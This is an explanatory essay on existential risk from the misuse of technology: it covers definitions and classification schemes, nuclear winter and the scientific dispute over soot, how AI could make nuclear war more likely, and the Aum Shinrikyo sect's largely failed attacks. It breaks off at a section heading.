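# How misuse of new technologies could destroy most of what humanity values: the realistic scenarios

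## What counts as losing most of what humanity values

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Human extinction is the clearest case. Others are a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuild, a tyranny that nobody can ever remove, and a stable, comfortable world that achieves only a small part of what was possible. An existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that first set out the concept formally, the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that humanity probably faced no significant existential risk until the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the impact of a large asteroid or comet. Nuclear weapons then created such a risk, and advances in biology and artificial intelligence (AI) have since added to the danger. Much of it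 now depends on how people choose to use technologies that work as intended.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is very severe harm on a world scale from which humanity may recover. The threshold for severity is a matter of convention. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, even if some region escapes it entirely. They consider one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small, and they leave open whether disasters between these levels qualify. Many global catastrophes have already happened by this measure. Their partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the influenza of 1918, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

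The Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes work on such risks, sets a much higher threshold, at a tenth of the world's population (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). That is roughly 800 million people today, or eighty times the lower figure. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the people then alive, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, gives that influenza as an example even though it sets the threshold at about 10 per cent.

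Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It sets no minimum death toll. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people can recover or find ways of coping. He called harms endurable if they can and terminal if they cannot, and counted a risk as existential only if it is both global and terminal. A genocide is terminal for a people but local, and a world recession is global but endurable, so neither is existential. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it. He added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable, and that such a Reich would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

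Two cases show how this standard differs from a death toll. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, which would make it by far the worst event in history. But ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. If the remaining three billion or so people and their descendants rebuilt, most of the future would still be open to them, so the war would not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom raised the possibility that a religious or ecological movement could come to govern the whole world, use advanced surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, and halt all further development. This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because no later generation could correct the founders' mistake.

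Whether a catastrophe counts then depends on a judgement about recovery, which nobody can test beforehand. For this reason, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the line between catastrophic and existential risks hazy and arbitrary. They argue that whether a single global catastrophe can change humanity's whole course is one of the great unanswered questions of history, and that forecasters struggle to predict economic output even a year ahead. In *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known survey of these dangers, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a partial answer with the idea of a risk factor: something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A nuclear war with billions of survivors would qualify, since it would leave the world much less able to deal with the next threat. Cremer and Kemp doubt this distinction too, because sorting dangers into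 direct risks and risk factors depends on how complete a story somebody can tell about each. They would ask instead how much a given event raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world when it strikes. That seems the better question where anyone can answer it, but it covers only extinction, so it can't be used to assess the bloodless world government.

The United States Congress also took the narrow view. A 2022 law, codified in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back on a global scale. It sets no numerical threshold for either. Under these definitions, a permanent world tyranny could count as a global catastrophic risk at most.

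### Bostrom's two classifications

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes by how they end. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. His list of causes includes nuclear war and engineered disease, but at the time he ranked the deliberate misuse of self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, which remain theoretical, as the most probable.

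In a *crunch*, humans survive but never reach what Bostrom called posthumanity, a condition in which people or their successors have abilities far beyond those of anyone now alive. The static world government is one example. Another is a civilisation that collapses after using up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, so that its survivors cannot rebuild. In a *shriek*, posthumanity comes about, but only in a narrow and poor form. A small group might control the first superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than any human, and remake the world to suit its own peculiar values. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in traces. Bostrom worried that competition could cause this. In a race to settle space, for instance, the winners may be those who put all their resources into further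 expansion and leave none for the things people value.

Tyranny is a crunch if the regime stops technological progress and a shriek if the regime masters technology and uses it badly.

Bostrom's revised scheme of 2013, as described by Cremer and Kemp, classifies outcomes by reference to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or levels off. Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair. Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity in good order but then wrecks what it has before fulfilling its potential. The first three categories match the bang, the crunch and the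 shriek fairly well, except that extinction no longer has to be sudden. Subsequent ruination matches the whimper less well, since a quick war between advanced societies would count as ruination but could hardly be a whimper.

Neither scheme has a class for misuse. People's deliberate choices could lead to any of the four endings, as could several other kinds of cause.

### Misuse and its neighbours

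Misuse is harm that comes from people's decisions about how to use a technology that works as they intend. Examples are a government launching its missiles at cities and a ruler having AI systems watch every citizen. In an accident, something fails or does what nobody wanted. Bostrom recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which was physically impossible, though no one knew that for certain at the time. Structural harm results from many people's separate and often reasonable choices without anyone intending it, as with climate change. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues ends that its operators did not choose, against their decisions.

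Authors disagree about how much counts as misuse. Grey and Segerie limit the term to people intentionally using AI to do harm. In his 2024 report *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin applies it to any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, and excludes only those in which AI clearly acts against its operators. (Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did.) In one of Martin's scenarios, a government builds a powerful surveillance system to stop rogue groups from using dangerous AI, and its uses gradually expand until it controls everybody. Martin counts this as misuse, but no one set out to do harm, so Grey and Segerie would presumably class it as a systemic risk, their term for a threat that emerges from AI's place in society and that no single actor intended. The wider definition is more useful for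 studying how most of the future's value might be lost, because several of the worst outcomes could happen without anybody wanting them.

The line between misuse and accident is also unclear. Bostrom observed that engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, states built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a standing risk of accidental war. Such a war would be an accident, but it would be possible only because of deliberate policy.

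Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids some of this by describing each danger on seven separate scales instead of giving it a single label. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from a system's competence or its failure, whether the source is a human or an AI, and whether cause leads to effect linearly or through feedback and cascades. An attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that AI helped to develop is classed as intentional, competent, human and linear. Chin links what others call structural risk to the scale for how cause leads to effect. Intent is a separate scale, so the same episode can be both structural and deliberate. An arms race is an example, because governments choose each weapon deliberately even though no one chooses the race itself.

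Loss of control over AI lies outside the subject of misuse, but published estimates often mix the two. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or an equally bad outcome. Those answers don't give a probability of misuse. Neither does Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind within a century, more than half of which comes from his one in ten for AI that does not share human aims. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly and wrongly reported the one in six as a chance of extinction. A 2019 survey that Martin draws on did separate the causes, listing three scenarios of AI takeover alongside war, misuse and "other". Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received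 about 40 per cent of the probability. The researchers who responded had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale that runs to 7.

### How visible, and how fast

People living through a nuclear war or an open tyranny would know that something terrible had happened. Such a loss is a drastic failure. A subtle failure is a loss of most value that need not look like a disaster to those inside it. Suppose a prosperous and orderly world settles permanently on values that are merely tolerable, and that nobody can improve them afterwards. Its citizens might live well and never suspect that anything was missing. (The case that such a pleasant future could hold very little value takes a longer argument.)

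Whether a loss is drastic or subtle is a separate question from how quickly it happens. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), helps to separate the two, although it is about speed and not visibility. On its decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events. Kasirzadeh finds this view in Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, on which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the buildup of greenhouse gases from individually trivial emissions.

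She illustrates this with an imagined world of 2040. Fabricated media have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals who once broke into household devices can now use networks of them to attack power grids. Citizens censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so once all of them are fragile, a modest shock can spread from one to the next and grow, even though each problem on its own looks like a matter for ordinary policy.

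The main weakness is that Kasirzadeh leaves open where the threshold for collapse lies, so an observer in that world could not tell whether it was near collapse or merely in bad shape. Martin rates slow decay as plausible but less severe than war, and similarly sees no identifiable way for general deterioration to lead to permanent loss.

The failure in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is slow but drastic, and people would easily see that things had gone wrong. A failure could also be fast and hard to notice. If a small group with the first superintelligent AI fixed the world's goals within a few days and then kept everyone well fed and entertained, most of the future's value could be lost in a week without much outcry. A whimper, in which values disappear over centuries with no trigger and no collapse, fits neither of her hypotheses. Visibility matters because people have time to respond to slow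 damage they can see, whereas a subtle failure may give no warning, however slowly it happens.

### Martin's decision tree

Martin's report turns several of these distinctions into a short series of questions. The series starts with all existential catastrophes except a takeover by hostile AI, and the first question is whether humans go extinct.

If humans go extinct because weapons killed them directly in a war that AI drove or worsened, the case falls under *war*. If the weapons were used in any other setting, it falls under *decay*, as does an extinction that happens because dependence on AI had made civilisation fragile. If humans survive but a stable social order permanently curtails their potential, Martin classifies the case as *totalitarianism* when that order is obviously horrible and as *non-anthropocentric disasters* when it is not. The latter is an awkward name for futures that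 are far worse than they might have been but don't look like dystopias. Examples include endless animal suffering, conscious AI systems that suffer, and "okay" values that a stable and fairly decent world regime has made impossible to improve. Martin leaves this last group outside the scope of the report.

The final question is the same as the split between drastic and subtle failure, but with different names. Martin uses decay to cover every way in which AI makes the world unstable short of war. The category therefore includes terrorism, even when a small group kills everyone with an engineered disease, alongside unemployment and misinformation. In the scenario that illustrates this, "21st Century Visigoths", AI spreads both destructive weapons and powerful tools of persuasion, so recruits become easier to find as the means of mass killing become easier to get.

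An irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, in which the survivors live in small farming or foraging bands forever, has no obvious category. Humans would not be extinct, and it is a stretch to say that a stable social order would be holding them back. Such a collapse is a central case in both of Bostrom's schemes. Martin comes closest to including it by treating collapse as something that makes extinction more likely, which assumes in effect that survivors would either recover or die out.

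### Whose values

All of this presupposes some idea of what the future ought to contain. Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definition assumes a very particular idea, based on three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that moving beyond present human biology has great value. Total utilitarianism is the belief that people should maximise the sum of well-being, so more happy lives are always better. Strong longtermism is the belief that, in some situations at least, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future. Few people accept all three. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broad group that includes total utilitarians.

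Their best example follows directly from Bostrom's 2013 scheme. Suppose humanity lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would call this a success, but because humanity never reaches technological maturity, the scheme counts it as permanent stagnation, which is in the same category of disaster as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how much depends on the word "desirable". He wrote that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would count as a major existential risk without some breakthrough in prolonging life, because nearly all of those people would be dead by then. He left open whether to define it that way.

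Ord's wording, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, looks more neutral. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then work out, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order is backwards, because nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential before knowing what that potential is. They also object that "drastic" and "large" are vague, and ask how much potential must be lost and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Those questions have no agreed answer. "Most of the value" is no more exact, so some cases will remain borderline.

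The objection has less force against the worst outcomes, as Cremer and Kemp partly accept. They concede a strong case that people with quite different theories of value should all be concerned about extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the people who would then never be born. Similarly, someone who cares about rights, self-government or freedom of worship has reason enough to dread permanent tyranny, even if they give no thought to posthumans or the settlement of space. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is easier than agreeing on an ideal. Irrecoverable collapse is more contested, because they see no reason why people who prize virtue or equality should find a future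 without industry abhorrent. Subtle failures are the most contested, and Martin's summary table has only question marks for their severity and likelihood.

Moral views that agree an outcome is terrible may still disagree about how it ranks against others. According to Bostrom and Cirkovic, how much worse an existential catastrophe is than any other depends on how much weight one gives to people who might exist in the future. A reader who gives them a great deal of weight would judge the bloodless world government far worse than a war that kills five billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild. A reader who shares Finneron-Burns's reasons could well judge the war worse.

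## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, most of them through famine. In the scenario behind it, the explosions kill about 360 million people. Smoke from burning cities then dims the sun and crops fail, so billions more starve over the next two years, many of them in countries that no missile hit. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in the early 1980s. It is the main reason to think a nuclear war could threaten civilisation everywhere, not only in the countries that fight it. Scientists still disagree about how likely it is, mostly because they disagree about how cities burn.

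### From explosions to famine

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can start fires kilometres away, and its blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, in which a single rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side. Hiroshima had a firestorm, as did Hamburg and Dresden after conventional bombing. Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven ground, according to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020).

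The fires produce soot. Rain washes soot out of the lowest layer of the atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher, while the ground beneath becomes colder, darker and drier.

The evidence for these later steps is fairly good. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. The smoke then travelled around the world for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest nuclear scenario that modellers usually study involves 250 times as much, so the fires confirm the mechanism but don't test it at that scale.

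The only evidence for larger amounts of soot comes from climate models, and separately built models all produce years of cooling. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026), by British researchers, simulates a war on the Ukraine-Russia border that puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year and Russia by about 5°C, and the effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) uses a Canadian model to simulate 12 to 24 million tonnes. With the smallest amount, the world warmed slightly in the first summer before it cooled. With the largest, it was still about 0.6°C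 colder, on average, six to fifteen years after the war.

The models agree less on how long the soot stays in the atmosphere. In the Canadian model, more than two-thirds of it came down within a year, and the amount of soot in the part that rose highest dropped to about a third of its peak in roughly three and a half years. In an American model that Hess describes, a comparable drop took more than eight years.

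In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how nuclear wars of six sizes would affect the food supply. The last column of the table below gives the number of people who would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year if every country stopped trading food and fed as many of its own people as it could.

| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food |
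|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

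In the largest war, temperatures over the world's croplands fall by almost 15°C within two years, and the calories from the main crops drop by around 90 per cent. The Indian news site Firstpost reports a similar result from a separate model at Penn State University, in which world maize yields fall by up to 80 per cent. Damage to the ozone layer would do further harm, though much less. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a small India–Pakistan war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

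The famine figures depend heavily on how people respond. The modellers assumed that countries eat all their stored food in the first year and switch half of their livestock's grain to human use. They left out some things that would help, such as cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses, new farmland and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms. They also left out things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light. The assumed halt in trade matters a great deal, because there would be enough food for everyone even after the largest India–Pakistan war if the whole world shared it evenly, fed all the livestock grain to people and wasted nothing. That is unlikely, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when food was plentiful, but it means that the figure of over two billion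 deaths is partly a forecast of how governments would behave. After the largest war modelled, even these measures would not be enough, and most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive.

The wars in the table are also very large. The last uses more warheads than the roughly 4,012 that all nine nuclear-armed states together had deployed in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The largest India–Pakistan war uses 500, the top of the range Hess gives for both countries' entire arsenals in 2025.

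### The dispute over soot

Hess compares two studies of the same hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs. In 2014, Mills and colleagues found that the war would bring the coldest average temperatures in a thousand years, shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days and destroy 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos found a much smaller cooling that stood out from normal variation for five years at most. Both groups used the same climate model, and when Reisner's team ran it with the soot that Mills's team had assumed, it produced much the same severe cooling. The two groups therefore disagree about what happens before the soot reaches the stratosphere.

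Mills's team used population density and other data to estimate the soot at five million tonnes, and placed it between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, where smoke from some earlier great fires had gone. Reisner's team simulated the fire itself and got 3.7 million tonnes, not much less, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres and rain soon removed it.

The simulated fire burned a suburb of Atlanta, chosen because good data existed for it and because a weapons laboratory did not like to pick a foreign city as a target. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who had worked on the earlier studies, and his colleagues objected that the suburb held less than a tenth as much fuel per square metre as any of the South Asian urban areas in question, far too little for a firestorm. They also pointed out that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although the wartime fires had burned for hours, and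 that it used dry air. Dryness matters because water vapour gives off heat as it condenses, and the heat pushes smoke upward. Plume calculations from 2022 support Robock on this point. To reach the stratosphere in the tropics, a dry column would have to start at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air. Simulated dry firestorms were less than half as hot as they needed to be, but moist ones reached the stratosphere.

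Reisner's team replied with new simulations in which four times the fuel produced only about twice the soot, and 72 times the fuel about six times the soot, because such intense fires run short of oxygen. They argued that concrete buildings would collapse into smouldering rubble that would not feed a firestorm, and that rain from a moist plume might remove more soot than Mills's team had allowed for. They also said their own estimate of 3.7 million tonnes of soot was 10 to 100 times too high because they had assumed that all the fuel turned into soot. If that is right, the total falls below 400,000 tonnes and the climate problem from a small war largely disappears. But the correction is based on burning vegetation, and Cheung and colleagues expect large city fires to produce sootier smoke than wildfires.

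*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, helps to reconcile the two sides. Its simulated plumes did contain moisture. According to the magazine ZME Science, the simulations produced a cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city districts burned and almost none if only suburbs did. That makes the Los Alamos result believable for Atlanta's suburbs but a poor guide to crowded city centres. The simulations don't show that modern city centres would burn as Hiroshima did.

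Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the dispute to who employs the scientists. University and civilian researchers tend to find severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, cast doubt on it. The laboratories do have this interest, but the Livermore result doesn't fit Ross's explanation well.

Less of the argument applies to a war between the largest powers. Hess reports Reisner's own estimate that attacks would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in one region to affect the climate significantly. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia could easily hit more cities than that.

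The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, largely declined to choose between the groups. Its committee did no modelling of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. The committee called scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" but found their understanding of fires, ecosystems and human responses substantially weaker. Because the uncertainty in each step adds to the uncertainty in the next, it gave no expected outcome for any war. It proposed smaller scenarios than many earlier studies had used, with 2,000 warheads in a major war and 150 in a regional one. It also thought a country was more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it. The National Academies want several teams to run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists did to find where their models of global warming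 differed.

The United Nations has appointed a 21-member scientific panel to study the same chain, including the radiological effects that the American committee left out. Its last broad study of the subject dates from 1988, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel was still consulting governments and experts in April 2026, as Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records, and UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* gives 2027 as the date for its findings. (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office.)

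On present evidence, a very large nuclear war would probably cool the world enough to cause famine far from the fighting, though nobody knows how much cooling there would be. A war between India and Pakistan could kill two billion people, but that is close to a worst case, since it would require very large arsenals, cities that burn fiercely and a collapse in trade.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

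Even in the worst case in the table, around a billion people survive, about as many as were alive in 1800. They would be spread unevenly. In the food model, Australia's wheat harvest holds up or shrinks only a little, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, although both would probably face large numbers of refugees. Extinction therefore looks unlikely, as RAND, an American research institute, has also concluded. Whether the loss would be permanent depends on whether the survivors rebuilt and what kind of society they built.

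There are good reasons to expect a recovery. Survivors could build on the farms, mines, universities and governments that would still be working in some countries. The worst of the cold would pass within about a decade. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, yet the towns, trades and written learning survived. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that the early steps toward civilization don't depend on a single stroke of luck. Even a very slow recovery could leave most of humanity's long-term future intact. Five hundred lost years would be terrible for everyone living through them, but they are a small part of the time humanity could have ahead of it.

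Losing specialist knowledge in a nuclear war would certainly slow recovery, but seems less likely to prevent it. No individual knows how to make a microchip or a modern antibiotic from raw materials, and much of what specialists know is practical skill that no book contains. But survivors would know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible, and could read about them in any surviving library, so they would be much better placed than the people who first had to discover them.

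Fuel would be a harder problem for rebuilding. Bostrom's worry about used-up coal and oil applies here, since Britain industrialised on coal that lay near the surface. There are some substitutes. Brazil still makes iron with charcoal, rivers can drive turbines, and ruined cities would be full of refined metal. A second industrial revolution without cheap coal might be slow, regional and hard on forests, but that doesn't show it would be impossible. The argument gets stronger if civilisation collapses several times, because each recovery would use up more of what the next one needs.

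Repeated collapse is a real possibility because a nuclear war might not use up all the weapons. If each side fired half its arsenal, the ruined states would still have the other half and strong reasons to hate one another. Later societies that regained nuclear technology would face the same danger.

Survivors might also rebuild under worse values. Governments that had closed their borders, seized food and decided who ate would have had years of practice at emergency rule. The National Academies list the loss of civil liberties among the possible consequences of a nuclear war. If such governments developed the next powerful technologies, they might use them to make their rule permanent. But values could also change for the better. After the Second World War, countries founded the United Nations and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It seems unsafe to assume that values would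 change for the worse, or that any change would soon wear off.

Earlier collapses can't show whether humanity would recover from a nuclear war, because they were regional and neighbouring societies stayed intact. The most reasonable view is that a nuclear war would probably be a global catastrophe from which humanity recovered, but nobody can responsibly rule out a failure to recover.

### Arsenals and promises in 2026

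Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Armed forces held 9,745 of these for possible use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that publishes their count, estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended on 5 February 2026. Jim Haywood of the University of Exeter, a co-author of the study of war on the Ukrainian border, has called for the treaty to be extended urgently.

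Less is public about AI in these forces. The Pakistani newspaper The News reports that AI currently seems to be used in nuclear command only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring, not for launch or targeting decisions. Governments keep such systems secret, so outsiders can do little to check this.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported the remark, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". None of these statements provides for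 inspections or defines what a human must do to be in control.

### How AI could make war more likely

That missing definition matters most when time is short. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so a president may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. An officer who receives a confident assessment from an AI system, with no time to check how it was reached, is formally in control but may do little more than approve it. If one side's forces begin to act faster than people can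 decide, the other side has a reason to hand more of its own decisions to machines, even if both would prefer to leave them to people.

AI that sorts radar and satellite data faster and more accurately would instead leave leaders more of the half hour to think, and might avoid mistaking sunlight on clouds for a missile launch. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether governments use the extra minutes to check warnings or adopt plans that assume a quicker launch.

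Fear of a rival's lead in AI could also help cause a war, which Martin ranks as the largest of the misuse risks. Nuclear deterrence works only while each side believes that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers, or break into the networks that carry launch orders, would weaken that belief. A government that feared losing its deterrent might disperse its weapons, give local commanders authority to fire, or strike first during a crisis.

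A technological lead could provoke a war even if it did not begin as a military one. Suppose one country seems about to build AI so capable that no other could ever catch up. It could promise not to exploit its position, but its rivals would know that nothing could hold it to that promise once it was overwhelmingly strong. Some of them might then prefer a war now, at rough parity, to permanent weakness later. They might start one because they believed the lead would be permanent, even if it was actually temporary or did not exist.

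One precedent is somewhat reassuring. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Attacking a nuclear-armed state is far more dangerous, and a leader would need to be very sure that the rival's advantage was real, lasting and bound to be misused. However, the United States could live with a nuclear-armed China and deter it. A government that expected a rival to have superintelligent AI might not think it could do the same.

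In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter, argued that even a first strike that met no retaliation could ruin the attacker, because the smoke would spread over its own fields. Ross calls this "self-assured destruction". If AI made a disarming strike look feasible, this risk would be one of the few remaining reasons not to launch one. But such a strike would mainly target silos, bases and submarines, many of them far from cities, and might produce much less soot than strikes that set cities on fire.

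## Aum Shinrikyo and others who might want mass death

Fear of retaliation, or of smoke over their own fields, can restrain leaders who want their country to survive, but not people who welcome the end of the world. The best-documented group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that it aimed to kill everyone except its own several thousand members.

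### The sect and its attacks

Shoko Asahara, who founded Aum in the 1980s, said he was the first enlightened person since the Buddha. He preached that the United States would start World War III with Japan, that the end would come in 1996 or a few years later, and that only his followers would survive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect claimed about 40,000 members worldwide by 1995. It earned money from electronics businesses and restaurants, and members had to sign over their estates. Many recruits were bright students and graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life.

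Asahara and other Aum leaders stood for parliament in 1990 and lost. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes Aum as one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, and considers that its failure to attract the following Asahara wanted was a significant factor in its turn to violence. The sect came to see all outsiders as enemies who deserved punishment, so it believed that an attack on the public would have no innocent victims.

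Aum Shinrikyo hoped to outlive the rest of humanity, but its two worst attacks killed 21 people. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto, killing 8 people and injuring 140. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five train cars in Tokyo during the morning rush hour, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,800. These casualty figures come from *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. The sect had also attempted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed.

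Both attacks also had narrower purposes. In Matsumoto the sect was trying to kill judges who were hearing a case against it, and in Tokyo it hoped to disrupt a police investigation. It is hard to tell how much the leaders were carrying out an apocalyptic plan and how much they were protecting themselves. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018. A successor group, Aleph, was still gaining more than a hundred members a year around 2020.

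### An organisation that worked against itself

Aum had money, scientists and dedication, and it kept trying to develop biological weapons for about five years. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded from its failure that killing large numbers of people with disease may be far harder than many had claimed. He thought sound scientific judgement was unlikely in a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent sect.

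Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, studied the sect for CNAS (2011), a Washington research institute. He found that the leaders in its closed inner circle kept the work secret but often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, finds that secrecy in covert programmes generally also limits how far knowledge can spread among the people doing the work. Much laboratory skill passes only between colleagues who work side by side. Aum lost some of this skill when security worries led the sect to move its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, according to Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ouagrham-Gormley's book. The leaders also acted in haste, ordering the Tokyo attack when they expected a large police raid within days.

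Until then the police had done little. Reader explains in an article for Radicalisation Research that the Japanese state had used the police to suppress dissenting religions before 1945. The post-war constitution guaranteed religious freedom, and any move against a sect reminded people of that repression. Danzig called the pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action made the sect shelve its weapons programmes several times.

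Aum's failure is encouraging, and it fits well with the idea that the traits that make people want to destroy the world may also make them bad at it. But Aum was only one badly run organisation, and its failure can't show that a calmer group with the same aim would fail too.

### Who would press the button?

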